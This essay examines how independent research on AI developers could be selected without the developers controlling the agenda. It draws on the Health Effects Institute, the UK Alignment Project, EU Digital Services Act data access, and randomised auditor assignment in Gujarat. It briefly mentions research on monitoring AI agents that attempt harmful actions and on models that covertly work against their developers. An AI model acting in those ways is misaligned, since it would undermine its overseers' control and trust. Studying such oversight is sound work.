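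One year of data from one company would rarely be enough to show a preference. In the invented example, the host accepted three of 30 inconvenient proposals and 14 of the other 70. A host with no preference would still produce a result at least that unfavourable to the inconvenient proposals about 18 per cent of the time by chance. Over three years at the same rates, that probability would fall to about 2 per cent. Several developers could collect enough data sooner by pooling their records, provided they agreed on what counts as inconvenient.

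Such a comparison would still miss research questions that applicants never submitted. An experiment could reveal some of them. A programme could have its own staff fill some places and outside reviewers fill the others, then invite each potential applicant, at random, to apply for one kind of place. If a larger share of the proposals sent to outside reviewers were inconvenient for the host, the difference would measure how much the prospect of being judged by the host had discouraged such proposals. The experiment would need about 300 proposals in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in that share from 30 to 20 per cent.

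## Panels between company money and researchers: the Health Effects Institute and the Alignment Project

A company can pay for outside research without choosing the projects if it gives the money to a panel it doesn't control. Carmakers have done this since 1980 through the Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit that studies air pollution. AI companies began doing something similar in 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, set up a research fund called the Alignment Project. HEI once arranged for independent researchers to work with confidential health records. The Alignment Project offers money and computing power, but these can't replace a developer's internal records.

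### How HEI keeps its sponsors at a distance

HEI grew out of talks in 1978 and 1979 between the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of car companies. The EPA set the limits on exhaust fumes and the companies had to pay to meet them, so each side had reason to doubt research the other had funded. They agreed to jointly fund an institute that neither would run.

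The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how the institute chooses and reviews studies. Nobody affiliated with a sponsor may sit on the board, but the EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree to its members, according to the institute's slides. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. The research committee writes the calls for proposals, has outside experts score the applications, and recommends studies for the board to approve. When a study ends, a separate review committee examines the report and publishes a critical commentary with it. Separating the committees is sensible because people who picked a study may be reluctant to admit that it went badly.

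Joint approval lets each side block nominees who favour the other. Suppose a board has four seats and ten qualified candidates, of whom three sympathise with the carmakers, three with the regulator and four with neither. If the carmakers chose alone, they could appoint their three sympathisers and one neutral, but if both sides have to agree, only the four neutrals are likely to be appointed. But both sides may also block experts who have strong views because they know the subject well.

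Sponsors can suggest topics and comment on draft calls for proposals, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. HEI also collects suggestions from academics, officials and nonprofits, and its committees decide the priorities. Committee members have to disclose their interests, and the board judges whether any conflict is manageable.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has looser rules for groups that only give advice. It may appoint sponsors' employees to these groups, including a committee on new vehicle technologies that it plans to convene by 2030 and expects to help guide its research. A carmaker's engineer on that committee could therefore draw attention to hydrogen engines and away from brake dust, although she couldn't decide who studies either.

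HEI still takes up questions that are inconvenient for its sponsors. Its experts' 2022 review of more than 350 studies strengthened the evidence that traffic pollution harms health, which carmakers probably did not welcome. HEI also pays for "accountability" studies, which test whether measures against pollution made people healthier. A negative answer could embarrass the EPA. Eight of the 48 studies that HEI started between April 2020 and March 2025 were accountability studies.

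### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known test began with the Six Cities study, which Harvard researchers published in 1993 and HEI had not commissioned. The study had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjustments for smoking and other differences, the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted of the cities, was 26 per cent higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. Differences in death rates between the cities closely followed their levels of fine particles, which come from sources such as engines and power stations.

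In 1997 the EPA set its first national limits on fine particles, relying heavily on this study and a larger one that used American Cancer Society data. The limits threatened to cost industry billions of dollars, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised confidentiality to the participants, who had shared private medical details. The refusal was reasonable, but it was also fair to want someone outside the original team to check a result with such expensive consequences.

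Harvard agreed to let HEI organise the check. HEI appointed an expert panel, which chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to reanalyse both studies. The team first audited the data against the original records and repeated the published calculations. It then tried other statistical models and added factors not considered in the original studies, to see whether the link with pollution would disappear.

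The team reported in 2000 that the link still held. It put the difference in death rates between the most and least polluted of the six cities at 28 per cent, compared with the original 26. For the Cancer Society data, the figure was 18 per cent instead of 17. Further analyses found that the link was weaker among people with more education. In the larger Cancer Society study, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, so fine particles might not have been the only cause.

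Both of HEI's sponsors had something to lose. If the link had disappeared, the EPA would have lost much of its case for the new limits. The link held up, so makers of diesel engines faced stricter rules. Either side would have found it awkward to call the people who checked the link biased, because both had helped approve the board that oversaw them.

This case is also unusually relevant to AI developers because the main obstacle was access to confidential records. Harvard kept control of its data but didn't choose who examined them. A developer could similarly let an outside panel choose who tests its monitoring, under strict rules on what information leaves the company. It might be less willing than Harvard, though, because Harvard was under pressure from Congress and had a published result to defend. A developer that has published nothing about its monitor's failures could simply decline.

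The argument continued after the reanalysis. In 2013 a House of Representatives committee subpoenaed the EPA for the underlying data because some politicians still wanted to see the records themselves.

### Slow, cautious and dependent on renewal

HEI's checks are slow. It formed a committee on shale oil and gas in 2015, started a research programme in 2019 and awarded the first grants in 2022. By early 2025 it had ten energy studies under review and had published none. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times while one study goes through such a process. HEI can start faster when it needs to. It invited proposals on air pollution and COVID-19 two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. A panel for AI research could choose projects as HEI does but use a much shorter review, especially for flaws that a developer needs to fix at once.

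HEI is also cautious and never recommends policies, which makes its findings easier for opponents to accept but leaves others to work out what should follow from them. Joint funding also protects only questions within the agreed subject. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, funded by another nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, found that some Volkswagen diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. HEI had not failed at its job, because it studies health, not whether companies obey the rules. But the discovery embarrassed both Volkswagen and the regulators who had missed the cheating, and Participedia, a database on public participation, lists Volkswagen among HEI's sponsors. A body that needs the consent of both companies and regulators is unlikely to be asked to investigate something that could embarrass both.

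HEI's sponsors renew their support every five years, based on its research plan. A sponsor that disliked a result could decline to renew. Participedia counts 27 sponsors from the motor industry. If they split half the core budget equally, each would provide less than 2 per cent of the total, so HEI could easily survive losing one of them.

Losing the EPA would be far worse, because HEI would lose about half its core budget and rely mainly on the industry whose pollution it studies. The possibility became more serious in July 2025, when the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists that office among the institute's supporters. Another part of the agency could take over the payments, so the closure did not necessarily end the EPA's support, but it shows how much a balanced arrangement can depend on one government's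 priorities.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The fund supports research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to stop them from causing harm if they don't. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* names public, philanthropic and company backers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research funder UK Research and Innovation, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The announcement gives no figure for Anthropic's contribution.

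This was a lot of money for a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Researchers who can get money elsewhere have less need to please a developer, so a large independent fund could reduce agenda skew even among people who never apply to it.

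In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and several other backers joined the Alignment Project, and its total funding rose to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. If the total includes Amazon's credits at full value, OpenAI and Amazon together provided almost two-fifths of it, before counting anything from Anthropic or Microsoft.

### Who writes the agenda

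AISI's alignment and control teams largely shaped the agenda, and AISI says they deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community underrates. Proposals must help answer either how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions or how to stop systems that do. Applicants may go beyond the listed topics, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* suggests looking for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This helps newcomers, but it also brings some of the companies' priorities into a fund meant to broaden the field.

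Seven outside experts advise on the fund's direction. The UK AI Security Institute describes one of them, Sydney Levine, as a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, the body to which Transluce can appeal. Kolter was an outside director, not an employee, and he was advising the fund before OpenAI gave it money. The advisers also include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and has no AI product to sell. Few experts in such a small field lack ties to a developer, so requiring advisers to disclose their ties is probably more realistic than banning them.

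Neither question covers the conduct of AI companies, so a study of whether a developer kept its safety promises wouldn't directly help answer them. The monitoring test our computer science teacher has in mind fits much better, since monitoring is one of the main ways to stop a system that attempts something dangerous. AISI accepts projects that investigate new threats as well as defences, so she wouldn't have to present her work as an improvement to a monitor.

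### From 800 applications to 60 grants

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two stages of selection. In the first, applicants explained their idea in up to 500 words and gave a rough budget and timetable. AISI's researchers judged the applications on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. In the second, each shortlisted applicant worked with one of those researchers for several weeks on a full proposal.

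An assessment panel that excluded these researchers reviewed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the exclusion was meant to avoid "advocacy bias", the natural wish to see a proposal win after spending weeks improving it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is fewer than one in 13 of all applications but 59 per cent of those shortlisted. AISI's own researchers rejected at least 94 per cent of the unsuccessful applications in the first stage, before the independent panel was involved. These researchers work for a government institute and have no model to sell, so this is much better than selection by a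 developer's staff. But the panel could not reinstate a good proposal that they had rejected, and AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback.

The rules also let each funder review applications and score them by its own criteria. A funder could use this right to check that a grant fits its charitable purposes, or to avoid paying for unwelcome research. Nothing public shows that a company did the latter. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money did not influence selection and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, because OpenAI announced its grant months after applicants had submitted their full proposals. Anthropic had backed the fund from the start, and it does not appear to have said whether it scored any applications. AISI could settle the matter by publishing which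 funders scored applications.

One grant raises a separate question about conflicts of interest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the fund's seven advisers, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won money to develop "Scientist AI", a system meant to judge how reliable its information is and make its reasoning easy to inspect. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and advising on a fund's direction is different from choosing its grants. It would still be useful to know who stepped aside from which decisions.

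The other projects AISI highlights are fairly theoretical. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. One is a mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system, and the other is a study of what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

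None of these five projects seems likely to produce bad news about a particular company, although the mathematical model could be uncomfortable for the whole industry. Five of the 60 projects are too few to support a conclusion about the rest. We would also expect this pattern from a fund that set out to attract mathematicians and economists, and from applicants who had no access to a developer's records.

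### Money without access

Successful applicants could receive £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing credits and advice from AISI's researchers. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average would be £450,000. This is generous, and it may be enough for theoretical work. But AISI's guidance mentions no access to unreleased models or companies' internal records, and the API credits it also advertises cover only public models.

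With such a grant, our researcher could hire two assistants and stage thousands of harmful actions, but like an OpenAI fellow she would have to test agents built from public models. The panel that approved her project cannot make a developer share its logs. OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its grant announcement, saying that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on their models and large amounts of computing. The companies can therefore support independent research generously while only they and the guests they choose can study the questions that need inside access.

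AISI might be able to narrow this gap, since it tells job applicants that its own staff have priority access to leading models. It could ask developers to extend that access to a few grant holders whom the panel has selected and AISI has vetted. Developers might fairly object that they agreed to trust a government institute, not 60 university teams, so they could start with two or three projects on AISI's premises. They would also have to commit in advance to providing access, or grant holders could face a delay like that of Social Science One's researchers, who waited almost two years for Facebook's main data.

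The fund's future is also uncertain. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. There is no sign that a company withdrew over a bad result, and many projects were probably still running. But without a regular programme, researchers cannot plan a career around the fund, which makes a fellowship at a developer more attractive.

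### What opposed funders add

| | Health Effects Institute | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the panel | A board that the EPA and industry both approve | Apparently AISI |
| Who sets the agenda | HEI's research committees, after suggestions from sponsors and others | AISI's researchers, with outside advisers |
| Sponsors' part in selection | None | May score applications by their own criteria |
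| What a sponsor can do after a bad result | Decline the next five-year renewal | Decline to pay for another round |
| Access to confidential records | Arranged for the Six Cities reanalysis | None advertised |

A funder of the Alignment Project has limited power to punish an unwelcome result during a grant, because the published grounds for ending payment concern projects that researchers can't complete, not what they find. But limits on publication may differ between funders, while HEI publishes every result.

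HEI and the Alignment Project differ most in what their funders want. The carmakers have a reason to look for mistakes when HEI reports that a pollutant is harmful, and the EPA has one when HEI reports that a pollutant is harmless. Each side also has the expertise to notice if HEI's agenda starts to leave out questions that the other dislikes. HEI's rules would be less effective without this rivalry, because someone has to care enough to complain when a committee bends them.

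The Alignment Project's funders mostly want the same thing, for alignment research to succeed. They include the British government, whose announcement of the fund described solving alignment as a way to remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. The government also has a duty to protect the public and may well defend a researcher whose results upset a company. But AISI does not regulate AI developers and relies on their cooperation to test their models.

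Competition gives the companies some opposing interests. OpenAI might welcome a study that found a weakness in Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic might welcome one about GPT. Neither would gain much from a finding that every developer's monitoring misses a third of harmful actions, because it would strengthen the case for regulating them all. Rivals are therefore useful as joint funders of comparisons between companies, but less useful for studying problems the whole industry shares. Investment ties between the funders also weaken the rivalry, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and Microsoft is one in OpenAI.

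Insurers would be a closer match for the EPA's role. An insurer that covers damage by AI agents loses money if a developer overstates how well it monitors them. An insurer expecting £100 million in claims could sensibly spend £1 million to find out which monitors work, and it would object if a developer tried to narrow the study. Banks and hospitals that rely on AI agents have similar interests. But none of them would have much reason to pay for research on political persuasion or lost jobs, so public money would have to cover such subjects.

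Getting AI developers to take part would be harder. Carmakers joined HEI when the EPA was going to limit exhaust fumes with or without their help, and they preferred limits based on research they could trust. No federal regulator in the United States has comparable power over AI models, so developers have less reason to give a panel anything more than money.

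## Selection by a public body or by lot

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, lets national regulators make the largest online platforms open their records to outside researchers. The regulator decides who gets the data and for which project. An experiment in India assigned auditors to factories by lot instead of letting the companies choose them. Under the EU's code of practice for AI, developers still choose their own evaluators.

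### The steps of an Article 40 request

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that applies the Act. The coordinator in the country where a platform has its European base makes the final decision on researchers' requests for that platform's data. For most of the largest platforms that country is Ireland, so most requests go to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Before the Act, researchers depended on platforms' voluntary schemes for such data, which limited what they could study, according to the regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

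A researcher has to meet seven conditions, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces. She must:

- belong to a research organisation, such as a university;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information;
- show that she needs the data, for the period requested, and that the request is proportionate;
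- use the data only for the purposes that the Act allows;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) lets a researcher study "systemic risks" in the EU or assess whether a platform's measures against them work. These risks can come from a service's design, how it functions or how people use it, and they include illegal content and harm to elections or children. The two purposes exclude many subjects, such as how a platform treats its staff. But the second is almost inherently inconvenient for platforms, because a study may find that a safety measure doesn't work. A platform can't remove such questions from the regulation the way a developer can leave them off its list of research areas.

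The researcher can apply directly to the Irish regulator or to the coordinator in her country, which gives an initial opinion and passes the application on. If the regulator approves, it makes her a "vetted researcher" for that one project and sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets the date and terms of access. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, which took effect at the end of October 2025, sets out most of the detailed procedure.

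| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for a change to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the change | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and start | Regulator and platform | 20 working days |
| Finish the mediation | Regulator and platform | Up to 40 working days |

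If every step took the maximum time, without extensions, the process would last about eight months. The regulator can shorten it by refusing mediation, which is voluntary and has to be paid for by the platform. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands, although the platform can still go to court.

### What a platform can object to

A platform can ask for a change only if it doesn't have the data, or if handing the data over would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It then has to propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would be good enough for the study.

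OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on much the same grounds, but it judges for itself whether they apply. Under Article 40, the platform has to convince a regulator, which considers how likely and how severe the harm would be and whether the terms of access already prevent it. The Commission adds that commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusal, but may justify stricter conditions. For example, a platform that wanted to protect its recommendation algorithm could ask researchers to work in a secure environment and take away only their results.

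The regulation also deals with a problem that Michael Wagner observed at Meta, where academics missed useful data because they hadn't known exactly what to ask for. Platforms have to publish a catalogue of the data that researchers can request, along with documents that explain it, such as codebooks and records of changes. The catalogue need not be complete, but researchers can ask for data that it omits. The Commission's examples include logs of changes to content moderation systems and the results of tests on new features before release. A platform could still leave its most awkward records out of the catalogue, and researchers who had never heard of them wouldn't know to ask.

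A platform can't end a study it has come to dislike. Only the regulator can withdraw access, and only if the researcher no longer meets the conditions and has had a chance to respond. In 2021, by contrast, Facebook could disable the NYU researchers' accounts without anyone else's approval.

### The first requests

Three researchers at two Dutch universities submitted one of the first applications. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how they asked for TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden payments to influencers seemed to have helped some candidates. They wanted public posts that were hard to collect, along with internal material such as the platform's moderation guidelines. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026.

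The application failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator found too little information about the researchers' independence, their data security, their need for the data and how they would publish without exposing personal information. They also failed to prove that they worked at a university, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. Two of the three researchers had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the result.

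None of these reasons concerns whether the study would embarrass TikTok. The researchers learned which conditions they had failed, so they know what to fix in a second application, and they mostly blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published guidance. This is much better than an unexplained rejection from a company, but the decision took nearly four months. The case also suggests that selection by a public body can skew research in its own way. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. A large university can provide all of these, but a small one may not, and its researchers may want to study different questions from those at a large one.

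Researchers submitted few applications in the first months. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 by May 19, mostly about social media, and said the coordinators were assessing them. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's note written some time after February, reports that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data for researchers. So by the spring, the procedure had not yet been tested on its hardest task, getting a reluctant platform to deliver complete and usable data on time, which Social Science One's panel could not make Facebook do.

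The regulator has more power than that panel did, because the Commission can fine a platform that does not comply. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for making it too difficult for researchers to get publicly visible data, which a different part of Article 40 covers. Under that part, the platforms themselves screen the researchers, as the Weizenbaum Institute explains, and in the first year researchers met inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker of researchers' correspondence in which no applicant to X had received direct access. Some were rejected, and others were repeatedly asked further questions.

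The tracker may exaggerate the problem, because people with a complaint are probably more likely to send it their emails. Still, a platform that screens applicants can delay a project indefinitely without refusing it, whereas the regulator has a deadline and has to explain a delay. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access and screen applicants faster, though X will still do the screening. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that the board of national coordinators had considered the plan insufficient.

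Selection by a regulator may be vulnerable to a conflict of interest, because one Irish authority handles most of the requests and Ireland gains jobs and tax from the companies concerned. The authority is legally independent, and nothing in the TikTok refusal suggests favouritism. But a staff shortage could slow all projects, including those inconvenient to the platforms, and so benefit the platforms even if nobody intended it.

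### Which AI services the Act covers

ChatGPT appears to be the first AI assistant to come under these rules. The EU had newly designated it as a very large search engine, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a September conference talk by Katrin Weller. The Act has no category for AI services, and ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web. Other AI products can be covered as features of a designated platform, and some of the 49 applications concerned such features.

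This could let researchers study questions that OpenAI's fellows and assessors aren't studying. A political scientist might request records showing how often ChatGPT gave voters the wrong polling date, and OpenAI would have no say in whether she was the right person to study them. But newly designated services have four months to prepare, so researchers have had little time to make such requests.

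The computer science teacher who wants to test a developer's monitoring would probably get no help from the Act. OpenAI's internal agents are not part of a search service it offers to Europeans. She would also need to stage harmful actions in a live system, and Article 40 lets researchers obtain data but does not permit them to experiment. A developer whose products have too few European users, or no search function, may not be covered by the rules at all.

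### Auditors by lot in Gujarat

The Digital Services Act also requires each very large platform to have a yearly independent audit, but the platform hires the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat introduced a similar rule in 1996, requiring factories with high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when the factories could no longer choose their auditors.

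The old system had sensible safeguards on paper. The state certified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors that filed false reports could lose their certificates. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

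The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them under new rules, which had four parts:

- a lottery assigned each factory an auditor that it had to use;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings;
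- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

The other 240 factories carried on as before. Near the end, engineers repeated readings at some of these too, and found that auditors had reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit when they were above it. For soot and other particles from boilers, only 7 per cent of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59 per cent of the engineers'. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

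Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so better auditors don't explain the change.

Factories with assigned auditors also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator punished extreme violations hardest. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories. Part of the difference comes from a few very high readings among the other factories, and it shrinks to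 between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap those readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

### How far the Gujarat result carries over

We can't tell how much of this came from the lottery. Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few factories to test each part, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and with checks alone, lenient auditors would still be popular with clients. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus itself mattered, though that comparison wasn't randomised.

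The Gujarat experiment also tested only whether auditors reported honestly, because the rules fixed which pollutants they measured and how they reported them. If the rules had left out a toxic metal, even an honest auditor would have left it out. Assigning evaluators to AI developers by lot could therefore make routine safety tests much more accurate without reducing agenda skew, if the developer still decided what the evaluator could examine.

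A lottery would help more where evaluators differ in judgment. In the earlier case, only one of five competent organisations would call a developer's risk report weak. A lottery would pick that organisation for one review in five on average, and the chance of picking it at least once in three reviews would be 49 per cent. A developer that expected this would have a reason to strengthen the report beforehand, much as Gujarat's worst polluters cut their pollution.

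A lottery needs enough qualified entrants, though. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study and 34 in the second. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they have different specialities, so a draw might pick a biosecurity group to study an AI agent's deception, which it would be unsuited to do. Separate draws for each speciality would solve this only if each speciality had several competent groups.

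### Who picks the evaluator under AI rules

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to testing their most capable models and to having qualified independent evaluators test them too. The developer appoints the evaluators, and can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it has searched and found nobody suitable. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. Such a call would let evaluators the developer hadn't thought of apply, but the developer would still choose among them.

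The 2025 text of AB 1405, a Californian bill, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would create a way to report their misconduct. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, another Californian bill, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer that obtained a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits. Under both bills, the developer would still choose the auditor or certifier.

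A list of approved auditors can keep out unqualified ones and make misconduct easier to punish, which is useful in a field with few standards. But Gujarat's factories also chose from auditors whom the state had certified and could strike off, and false reports were still common. AI evaluators may well behave better, because several of them publish under their own names and METR takes no fee. The risk is greater with commercial certifiers under a scheme like SB 813. If ten approved bodies competed for five developers, one known to be strict could soon have no clients. In any other measure that requires outside evaluation, including Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, the provisions that matter are those on who appoints the evaluator, who pays and who can end the contract.

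The AI Act itself has a stronger provision than the code. When the European Commission needs to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. This is closer to bank supervision, since the developer does not choose the experts. However, the Commission would choose the question as well as the experts. A researcher with an inconvenient idea could suggest it to the Commission, but unlike an applicant under Article 40, she would have no right to an answer by a deadline.

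## How a selection panel at a developer could work

Evaluators have published their own conditions for working inside AI developers, but most of these apply only after the developer has chosen which researchers to host. If a panel filled some of the places, the developer would no longer make every choice itself. It could still undo most of the benefit, however, if it had a loosely worded veto over the panel's choices.

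### What evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Evaluators complete a checklist about themselves and the terms they worked under. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, such as staff who also work for the developer or its direct competitors. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the standard.

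AEF-1 therefore covers who is chosen, but only by testing an evaluator the host has already picked. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers the test too easy. The checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses people who have just left a developer or hope to join one. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still truthfully answer "No" on the checklist. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, but someone who read only the checklist would not have known about it.

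The standard also lets a developer's competitor own part of an evaluator if the evaluator discloses the stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but OpenAI and its critics might both want to know whether Anthropic still owns shares.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18, 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They want developers to avoid evaluators that the developer owns or governs, that have "other significant commercial business" with the developer, or whose payment depends on the findings. Accenture, which Anthropic announced as an evaluator the same day, would probably fail the condition on commercial business. That condition is sensible, although some signatories have an interest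 in it because they run organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work.

The signatories also want each developer to host several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints. Their list of subjects includes real-world incidents and the company's own oversight practices, which OpenAI's four pilots mostly leave out. The remaining conditions, which apply after selection, include access equal to that of highly privileged employees, direct contact with the company's board, and funding that continues even if the evaluator reaches an unflattering conclusion.

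METR's conditions of October 14, which CNA summarised, all concern what happens afterwards, such as openness about limits on access. METR also requested private interviews with staff, which could still broaden the agenda because an engineer may mention a problem the evaluator hadn't known to ask about.

The principles that Apollo Research published on September 30 also deal mainly with the assessment itself. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. This makes the task clear but gives the developer some influence over what evaluators examine. If a company has never claimed that its staff follow up every serious alert, an evaluator who tests only its claims has no reason to check whether they do. Apollo calls the principles a minimal starting point and wrote them for one kind of risk: models that covertly work against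 their developers.

None of the four proposals appears to take the choice of evaluator away from the host. An older proposal, from March 2024, came closer. Researchers who wanted a safe harbour for AI testing also asked companies to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications. They hoped this would ease concern about companies selecting their own evaluators, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). But they wanted protected accounts for testing public models, which a company can grant much more easily than it can host a researcher in its office.

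### Twelve places

This design combines rules that exist elsewhere, and no developer appears to use it. A host offers 12 four-month places. It fills six itself, as it does now, and an outside panel fills the other six from all the remaining sound proposals. The host submits its list first so that it can't adjust its choices to the panel's.

The panel can choose proposals by merit or by lot. Choosing by merit makes sense if reviewers can tell which proposals are best. But Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that people haven't figured out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. In a field this unsettled, ranking the tenth proposal above the twentieth may mostly reflect reviewers' taste, and a lottery among the sound proposals would sacrifice little quality. The panel could also combine the methods, admitting the two or three proposals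 that every reviewer ranks near the top and drawing lots for the other places.

In the earlier example, 30 per cent of the 100 proposals dealt with inconvenient questions, but only 17.6 per cent of the projects the host accepted did. If a panel with no preference made the selection, about 30 per cent of the accepted projects would deal with such questions. The table shows the average result for 12 places under different assumptions.

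| Arrangement | Inconvenient projects | Share of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Host fills all 12 places | 2.1 | 17.6% |
| Host and panel fill six each | 2.9 | 23.8% |
| The same, but the host vetoes a third of the panel's inconvenient picks | 2.4 | 19.9% |
| The same veto, but half of the vetoes fail on appeal | 2.6 | 22.0% |
| Host and panel fill six each, and the host picks no inconvenient projects | 1.8 | 15.0% |

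The panel adds about three inconvenient projects over four cohorts. That is a modest gain, though even one good test of a developer's monitoring could be very valuable. Luck also matters with so few places. If the panel chose entirely by lottery, about one cohort in nine would have no inconvenient project in the six places it fills.

The panel would probably also change what people propose. When the host filled every place, an ordinary proposal was twice as likely to be accepted as an inconvenient one. If the panel filled half the places, the ordinary proposal would be about 1.4 times as likely to be accepted, so applicants would have less reason to drop an inconvenient idea.

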